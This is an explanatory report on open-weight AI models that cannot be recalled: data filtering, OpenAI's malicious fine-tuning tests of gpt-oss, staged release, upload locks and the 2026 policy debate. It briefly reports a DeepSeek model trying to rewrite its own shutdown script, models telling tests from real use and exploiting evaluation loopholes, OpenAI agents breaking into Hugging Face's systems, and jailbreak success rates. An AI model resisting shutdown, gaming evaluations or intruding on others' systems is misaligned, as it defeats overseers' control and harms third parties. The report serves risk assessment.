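Filtering works poorly against toxic language. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works better on scientific knowledge because it consists of precise facts from a small share of the documents, which a model can't easily work out without seeing those documents. Abusive language, they suggest, requires no special facts, and a model can pick it up from ordinary language.

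The positive results have limits too. The models were small, handled only text and had no training in following instructions. They were also weaker than other models of their size, because the team stopped training them once the unfiltered version reached 50% on WMDP-Bio. A larger model might piece together missing knowledge from the remaining training data. Casper and colleagues list this possibility among their 16 open problems, along with whether models that learn more from each document need stricter filtering. They also report that another team found one form of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and Kyle O'Brien led both *Deep Ignorance* and the list of open problems, so the list is not an independent assessment of the method.

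Cybersecurity may be the hardest subject to filter from training data. Finding and fixing a flaw in a program takes largely the same knowledge as exploiting it, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate the two. Bengio and colleagues add a commercial obstacle, which is that strong coding ability is among the things customers value most. A developer could filter out specialised virology and lose few customers, but hardly any would buy a programming model that had not been trained on material about software vulnerabilities.

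Filtering the training data would have done little for most of the models that developers have withdrawn. WizardLM-2 was released without a toxicity test, and filtering works poorly against toxicity. VibeVoice could imitate voices because it had learned from ordinary speech, which every speech generator needs. Filtering would have helped more with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Removing the abuse images from its training data would have spared the children in them from having those pictures used again, and removing pornography as well might have made it harder for the model to produce new abuse images. Offenders could still have fine-tuned the model on their own images.

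## Which checks must come before release when there is no recall?

Before publishing weights, a developer has to finish any check that could find a flaw serious enough to make it want to withdraw the model. The operator of a hosted model can sometimes keep testing after launch, because it can reverse the launch. A developer of open weights also has to test what the model could do after other people modify it. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025 and published a detailed account of the results.

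### The cost of skipping a test

Suppose a safety test has a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw but would delay a launch by a week, and that the delay would do 1 unit of harm. If a hosted model with that flaw would do 10 units of harm before a rollback, the expected harm from skipping the test is 5% of 10, or 0.5 units. That is less than the harm from the delay, so the developer can defend launching first and testing while people use the model.

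If the developer publishes the weights instead, the flawed model stays in circulation. Suppose it does 100 units of harm over the years. The expected loss from skipping the test is now 5 units, five times the loss from the delay, so the test must come before release. With these figures, the test is worth the delay for open weights if the chance of a flaw is above 1%, compared with 10% for a hosted model.

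The example assumes that the test always finds the flaw and that the developer can then fix it. The table gives the expected saving from testing first when the test may miss the flaw. That saving has to exceed 1 unit to justify the delay.

| Share of flaws the test finds | Saving for a hosted launch | Saving for an open release |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 5 |
| Half | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| One in ten | 0.05 | 0.5 |

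A test that finds half of all flaws is still worth the delay for an open release. A test that finds a tenth of them isn't worth the delay, but the release isn't safe either way, because the expected harm is 5 units without the test and 4.5 with it. The developer needs a better test or a very good reason to publish anyway.

Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang adds that Anthropic, even after extensive evaluation, could not confidently rule out that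 Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hosts that model, so it can watch for such use and cut it off. A developer with the same doubt about a model with open weights would have to settle it before publishing the weights.

If the developer can't fix the flaw, it can avoid the harm only by cancelling the release, which also loses the release's benefits. If those benefits are worth 40 units, finding the flaw saves 60 units instead of 100. The test is then worth 3 units, which still justifies the delay.

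The example also includes everyone's losses, but a company may not count them all. The developer loses customers or attention because of the delay, while other people suffer most of the harm. A team that considers only its own losses could skip a test the public would want, which is a good reason to give someone outside the team a say.

### Why OpenAI delayed gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to release its open-weight model in June 2025. Altman postponed it that month because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025), so the first delay was not for safety reasons.

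On 11 July, he again postponed the launch, which had been planned for the following week. This time he said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post that Gizmodo (2025) quoted, adding that this was new for the company. His colleague Aidan Clark wrote of the model, "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

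OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, noted that OpenAI had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2. The larger model takes up about 65 gigabytes, which a fast connection can download in minutes, and runs on a single data-centre processor.

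### Training the model to do harm

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, but that measures only the published version, which attackers can retrain. OpenAI therefore retrained the model to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a procedure it calls malicious fine-tuning.

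The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good equipment for training models and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could collect specialised data but not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

First, the team rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed about the same. For biology, the team then trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. In early experiments it was weakest at debugging laboratory protocols, so the researchers had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, contests to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

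OpenAI compared the results with its "High" threshold. A model reaches this level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had already judged o3, a hosted model, to be below High, so it used o3 as a reference point.

A refusal rate can be very misleading, as one test of gpt-oss shows. The test consisted of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts scored about 20%. The published model scored roughly zero because it refused to answer, but the maliciously fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts.

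The fine-tuned model did less well on other tests. It still fell short of experts at debugging protocols, and it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point. In further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528.

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking, and its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. OpenAI also set up five simulated computer networks, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack on any of them without hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly or gave up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make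 that many attempts privately on a copy of some software, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

### How much did the release add?

OpenAI also tested whether gpt-oss would add biological capabilities that existing open models didn't already provide. On most tests, another open model scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological capabilities but would not significantly advance the frontier.

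OpenAI had not maliciously fine-tuned the rival models, so the comparison probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. That error would be on the side of caution, because it would overstate what gpt-oss added.

But the marginal risk also depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, which SecureBio had found to be somewhat weaker than the fine-tuned gpt-oss. When two stronger open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during testing, OpenAI added them to the comparison. The marginal risk of gpt-oss then shrank, although the model itself had not become safer.

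Wallace and colleagues recognise that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any single release making a clear jump. If every new model scores 3 points above the best existing one, ten releases raise the score by 30 points, yet each developer can truthfully say that it added very little. A release gate therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with what is already available.

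The "worst case" is also limited to what OpenAI could produce in the summer of 2025. The team acknowledged that its training data was limited and its tools were simple. It also didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. People who downloaded gpt-oss can keep trying for years, using methods that didn't exist when OpenAI ran its tests.

### What outside reviewers could check

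Three outside parties reviewed the method before the release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added a test based on unpublished laboratory protocols, so that the model couldn't have seen the answers in training.

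METR made 17 of the recommendations. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted 9, but the figures in METR's summary add up to 8. METR considered six of the recommendations urgent and believes that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six.

The review had a narrow scope. OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. The reviewers worked from an early draft with results for a different model, o4-mini, and OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss afterwards. METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It had also signed a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve METR's account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to the confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

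OpenAI's definition of the attacker left out a plausible route to misuse. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. Someone with far less money could adapt that model for harm. Because people routinely build on one another's modified models, a developer should consider more than what a single attacker could afford.

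METR's main remaining concern was the High threshold itself. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore judge how well OpenAI ran the tests, but they have to take its word that the model passed. The Galactica paper similarly reported safety scores without setting a minimum for release. Publishing a threshold before testing would make it much harder for a company to change it after seeing the results.

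### How open-weight developers test in 2026

A year later, some developers publish extensive tests of their models as released. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six open models, describes 88 safety tasks in English. Each model produced 16,458 answers, which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra graded. K2-Horizon also attempted 311 tasks as an agent, able to take actions such as browsing the web, running code and changing files. Some of these tasks contained direct malicious requests, while others hid hostile instructions in material the model had to read. For comparison, the developers ran both sets of tests on two leading open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

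These tests cover more everyday uses than OpenAI's worst-case study did, and running the chat tests on all six sizes is good practice. But they don't show what a model would do after retraining, so a developer of a very capable model needs both kinds of test.

DeepSeek has promised a stricter process for its most capable models. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model as a service and for releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model available and with leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that the policy can restrict the release of weights.

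A test published about a week earlier shows why a model might pass one approval and fail the other. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases when the provider's filters were on and 40% when they were off. The relevant figure for an open release is 40%, because the filters don't come with the weights. DeepSeek's policy is too new to show whether the company will hold back a model it would like to publish.

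Developers also need to test every version they release. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is a variant of DeepSeek-V3.2 with very strong mathematical reasoning. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) measured how often test prompts drew unsafe behaviour from each model.

| Model | Without a jailbreak | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |

The benchmark's developers suggest that specialising the model may have displaced some of its general safety. A comparison of two models can't establish that, and DeepSeek may have given Speciale less safety training. Whatever the cause, a developer that had tested only V3.2 would have badly misjudged Speciale's safety.

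Results from developers who assume different attackers are hard to compare. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description of its attacker covers skill, equipment and money but sets no time limit. This omission is significant for open weights because the attacker can keep the model indefinitely.

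### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can learn more about a model before publishing it by widening access gradually. Özcan and colleagues recommend tying each level of openness to demonstrated safety. Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind the open model Inkling, also supports staged releases in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It asks whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready for it, and aims to choose the most open option the evidence supports.

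In the first stage, the developer offers the model only as a hosted service and keeps the weights. Users will try things the testers never considered, and the developer can see what they do. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic was able to discover people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development partly because the model runs on a system the company oversees. Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

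A few weeks of hosted access could have changed two of the earlier withdrawals. Galactica's demo failed within two days, but Meta had already published the weights. Microsoft found misuse of VibeVoice less than two weeks after its release. If either company had offered only hosted access at first, it could have considered the problem before deciding whether to release the weights.

The hosted stage doesn't reveal every kind of misuse, though. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a simple interface makes a model more accessible to malicious people with few computer skills. A hosted service therefore reveals a lot about casual misuse, but skilled attackers may wait for weights they can run unobserved.

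In the second stage, vetted testers look for what those attackers might do. They need to fine-tune the model and run it without filters. It is safer to let them do this on the developer's servers and take away only their results, because weights given to testers can leak. Meta's first LLaMA models leaked about a week after it began sharing them with approved researchers. Testers also need permission to attack the model. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

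Public release of the weights comes last, and only if the earlier stages support it. The developer should decide in advance which findings would stop the process, or the stages will only delay a release it has already promised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar sequence in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before outsiders get it. Publishing weights calls for one more review, because OpenAI relies partly on monitoring after deployment and can't monitor a model on someone else's machine.

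Staging takes time and money, and a small research group may be unable to run a public service for months. For a modest model, it could skip that stage and ask another laboratory to test the model. Deadlines can also cause trouble. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving American companies some antitrust protection if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. Users could plan ahead, but a company that missed a date could lose that protection as well as publicity. The arrangement would be safe only if a failed evaluation excused the delay.

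Some checks have to come before any of these stages. Stable Diffusion 1.5's developers could have found many of the abuse images in its training data by checking the data against databases of known material before training. Hosting the model for a few months would probably not have revealed them.

### Locking the upload

A test protects nobody if staff can publish the model without running it, as happened with WizardLM-2. Ordinary access controls can prevent this. Researchers can upload a model to the company's private storage, but their accounts can't make it public until a second person, preferably from outside the team, confirms that it has passed every required test. Software companies already use a similar control when they require a colleague's approval before new code goes into a product.

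Release approval should apply to specific files. When testing starts, the system records the SHA-256 hash of each weights file, and the test results refer to those hashes. The publishing tool rejects any file whose hash isn't on the approved list. The upload fails if a researcher retrains the model the night before the launch or adds an untested compressed version.

OpenAI's worst-case tests would not have met this rule, because Wallace and colleagues ran them on a near-final version of gpt-oss, which they say had similar capabilities to the finished model. That is a reasonable way to save time on long experiments, and the company also tested the release version for its model card. A stricter release check would require the team to repeat a few of the worst-case tests on the final files.

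The lock adds a few minutes to each release, far less than most tests take, but it works only if the second person checks. Someone who gets the request an hour before a public announcement may approve it without reading the results. The tool can help by requiring a result for every item on the list and by sending any request for an exception to a senior manager, whose name is recorded.

A lock can't make up for a badly chosen list of tests. VibeVoice might have passed a toxicity test, because the problem was whose voice it could imitate. A lock also doesn't stop a researcher from copying the weights and uploading them from a personal account, so the company also has to limit who can copy the files.

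## Is it a harm or a benefit that open weights cannot be recalled?

The inability to recall open weights benefits people who depend on a model but is harmful when the model turns out to be dangerous, so whether it does more good than harm depends mostly on what the model can do. The best-documented harm from a withdrawn open-weight model is the use of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make child abuse images. The larger fears, about biological weapons and serious cyberattacks, concern models more capable than any open-weight model that developers have withdrawn so far.

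### How far behind are open models?

A permanent mistake does more harm when the model is more capable. New abilities usually appear first in hosted models, whose operators can restrict or switch them off. The lag between the best hosted models and the best open ones is therefore roughly how long a new ability can still be withdrawn.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. On its index, which combines many measures of ability, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months and 7 points, so by this measure open models have not been catching up lately. They have come closer over a longer period. A 2024 Epoch report, cited by Özcan and colleagues, put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending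 on the task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking and related skills as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber skills at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

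A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. British and American government evaluators jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. It also did not refuse to help with attacks.

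If a hosted model first shows a dangerous ability in January, an open model may have it by the summer. Until then, the operator of the hosted model can watch for misuse and close accounts, and software makers can fix the flaws the model finds. The Decoder reported that AISI warned that a narrower gap between hosted and open models leaves defenders less time to prepare.

### Keeping a model that others might take away

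A government order took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, and its users had no say. Nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model in the same way from a company running it on its own machines.

A provider can also refuse a request that a customer urgently needs answered. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading hosted models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked them, according to the Manhattan Institute. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own servers, so its developer could not have refused their requests or withdrawn the model partway through.

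### Research that others can repeat

Scientists need to be able to repeat one another's experiments, which is difficult if the model they used no longer exists. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how often this is likely to happen. They used GPT-4o to search about 61,000 biomedical abstracts published since 2022 for the names of language models that researchers had applied to a task. Two people checked 50 of the results and found them 96.2% accurate on average.

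The study covers the 50 models that appeared most often, with 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. For 3,715 of those mentions, or 41.6%, the model's retirement date came before the paper's publication or within two years after it. In 256 cases, the model had already been retired when the paper came out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was available for only 16 months, and a third of the 172 papers that used it appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

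The problem is worse for hosted models than the overall figure suggests. That figure includes open-weight models (12.2% of mentions), which Wolfrath and colleagues counted as never retiring, and commercial products without a published retirement schedule (10.1%). The 3,715 mentions are about 54% of the 6,936 mentions of commercial models that have trackable versions. That share could rise further, because OpenAI had not yet set a retirement date for GPT-4o, the second most common model in the study.

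A paper's findings may still be right after its model is retired, and other scientists can test the same idea on a newer model. But if they get a different answer, they can't tell whether the first team made a mistake or the models differ. To repeat the original experiment, they need the original prompts and settings as well as the right weights. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models for work that must stay repeatable for a long time, and archiving the weights alongside the paper.

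A withdrawn open-weight model remains available only if somebody has kept a copy. Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 within hours of releasing it, so a scientist who wanted to repeat an experiment with it today would probably have to use an unauthorised mirror. Copies that stop a developer from fully withdrawing a model also let others check research done with it.

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) gives an example of how quickly access to models can disappear. Between 30 May and 11 June 2026, Sarkar tested how consistently language models identify the structure of a prompt. By 17 August, the service he had used no longer offered ten of the fifteen models named in the study, including four of the eight in its main ranking. He had tried some of the ten only as substitutes. The service had dropped all ten in two batches, on 16 June and 15 July.

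All of these models were open, so the withdrawal ended only one company's hosting. Anyone with a suitable computer could probably still download Gemma 3 12B, which came second in Sarkar's ranking, and run his tests on it. But the results might not match, because Sarkar could not verify which weights the service had been running. He could still defend his analysis because he had saved 293 of the models' original outputs.

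Scientists would get much of this benefit without a public release. A developer that retires a hosted model could leave the weights with a university or national archive, where identified researchers could use them to repeat others' experiments. This would not help a business that wanted to keep its product running.

### Does the danger fade as a model ages?

Whether a permanent release does lasting damage depends on its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing that risk and applies them to software that finds security flaws and to sexual images altered to show a real person without consent.

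| Step | Finding software flaws | Altering sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who would do what? | Hackers, from individuals to states, search for flaws automatically | Individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. How large is the risk already? | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photo editing and face-swapping software already exist |
| 3. What defences exist? | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove known images |
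| 4. What do open models add? | No known case of successful use by attackers | Easy images of specific people, with documented victims |
| 5. How easily can defences adapt? | Defenders can use the same models | Poorly, because the models run on phones and laptops |
| 6. What is the assessment assuming? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Released models will remain open to misuse |

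Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for finding flaws and considerable for altered images. They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The exception was the June 2023 study of AI-generated child abuse material by researchers at Stanford and Thorn.

The 2024 conclusion about software flaws may not hold for newer models. GLM-5.3 can write working exploits for some known browser flaws, so its developer could not rely on an assessment of models from two years earlier. But the models that Kapoor and colleagues considered have not become much more dangerous since. A criminal who wants help with hacking has little reason to use Llama 2 now that better open models are available.

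The harm from being unable to recall a model can shrink as newer models replace it. Suppose a new open model leads to 10 extra attacks in its first year, and this number halves every year because attackers switch to newer models. The total approaches 20 (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on), so recalling every copy after one year would prevent at most 10 attacks. If nothing replaced the model and it caused 10 extra attacks every year for a decade, the total would be 100, and the same recall would prevent 90.

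An open model's marginal risk has to be measured against other tools that an attacker could actually use. A hosted model that refuses to help doesn't count as one, however capable it is. If attackers switch from an old open model to a more dangerous new one, the old model's marginal risk falls, but people are no safer.

Some harms don't require the best model. A cloned voice only has to convince a worried relative on the phone, and a model that could do that in 2025 will still be able to in 2030. An abuse image harms the child it depicts even if a newer model could have made it more realistic.

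An old model can become more attractive to people who want to misuse it if its successor is more restricted. This may have happened with VibeVoice after Microsoft gave its successor fixed voices. The old model's marginal risk falls only if another unprotected model is just as good and as easy to get, which may well be true for voice cloning.

How quickly defences improve also matters. An old model's attack on a browser stops working on computers whose owners have installed the fix. Protecting a population against a new virus takes much longer, so a model that could help somebody make one would remain dangerous for longer.

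Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only known risks and does not weigh them against the benefits of a release. The first limitation is more serious for open weights, because an unforeseen danger may appear only after release.

### What harm has anyone traced to a withdrawn model?

The evidence differs greatly between the models that developers have pulled.

| Model | Reported harm | Evidence |
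|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Child abuse images | Partnership on AI stated that people were still making them with the model three months after its deletion |
| VibeVoice | Unspecified misuse | Microsoft's statement, without examples or numbers |
| Galactica | False and offensive scientific text | Examples from the public demo, with no known case from the downloaded weights |
| WizardLM-2 | None known | Microsoft withdrew it over a missing test |

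Even for Stable Diffusion 1.5, nobody has shown how much abuse would have stopped if every copy had been deleted in August 2024. Offenders could have moved to another open image generator. Kapoor and colleagues describe the spread across the internet of pornography made with models derived from Stable Diffusion, including images of real people who had not consented, but they discuss the whole family of models rather than version 1.5 specifically.

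Voice cloning is a plausible danger, but the evidence on it is more limited. The voice-cloning study that Kapoor and colleagues assessed clearly identified the threat but only partly examined how much open release added to it.

No public evidence connects a withdrawn open-weight model to a biological attack. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred. They warned against treating this as proof of safety, because the models were improving quickly and clear evidence might come too late to act on.

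The evidence for the benefits is uneven as well. Fable 5's users certainly lost their model, and Sarkar can no longer repeat his study on the service he used. Wolfrath and colleagues counted experiments that others will not be able to rerun exactly, but they did not count scientists who tried to rerun them and failed.

### The industry letter and its critics

In July 2026 the release of Kimi K3 led to talk in Washington of restricting Chinese open models. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that a White House official had accused Moonshot of improperly using American models to build K3. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter defending open weights, and OpenAI and Google signed it that weekend. Anthropic was then the only leading AI developer that had declined to sign, according to Axios'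 *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that released weights are beyond their developer's control and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". Signatories Meta, Microsoft, Google and Runway know this from experience, since each has pulled a model or closed access to one. The signatories still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outsiders can find and fix more weaknesses when they can examine the weights. They also want customers to be able to keep what they have built without depending on a single provider.

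The letter does not explain what should happen when a released model proves dangerous. It favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That rule is workable for a hosted model, because the operator can act once the harm is clear, but with open weights it would mean waiting until the most effective response was no longer possible.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post Anthropic published on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and said that his company had never sought a ban. He agreed that open weights give customers more control, but he considers capable open models potentially riskier than closed ones, partly because nobody can withdraw them. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would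 not help, because those businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks.

Amodei also disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. This is a forecast, and he presented it as a question to be answered by testing. If he is right, a permanent release would be much more dangerous in biology than in fields where defenders can respond within weeks.

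Critics doubt Anthropic's motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published two days before the letter, noted that companies selling closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration, has warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. That is a fair reason to examine who would run Amodei's tests and which models they would cover. But the signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Featherless has sold access to WizardLM-2.

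Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, accused Anthropic of inconsistency because it had made much the same argument for itself in June, when the government took its model offline. The comparison is only partly fair. Anthropic objected to the order and its thin explanation, which is compatible with believing that somebody should be able to withdraw a dangerous model. But its customers did experience the loss of control that the letter warns about.

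Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, took a position between these two a year earlier. They write that open weights have "no undo button" but see no general need to withdraw existing models, many of which may be low-risk. For a model that exceeds a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, they propose letting only verified researchers download it, as the UK Biobank does with sensitive health data. Those researchers could keep a fixed version for their experiments, and the developer would know whom to contact if it found a serious flaw. Businesses that also wanted to keep a fixed version could not do so under this proposal. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to release even to verified researchers.
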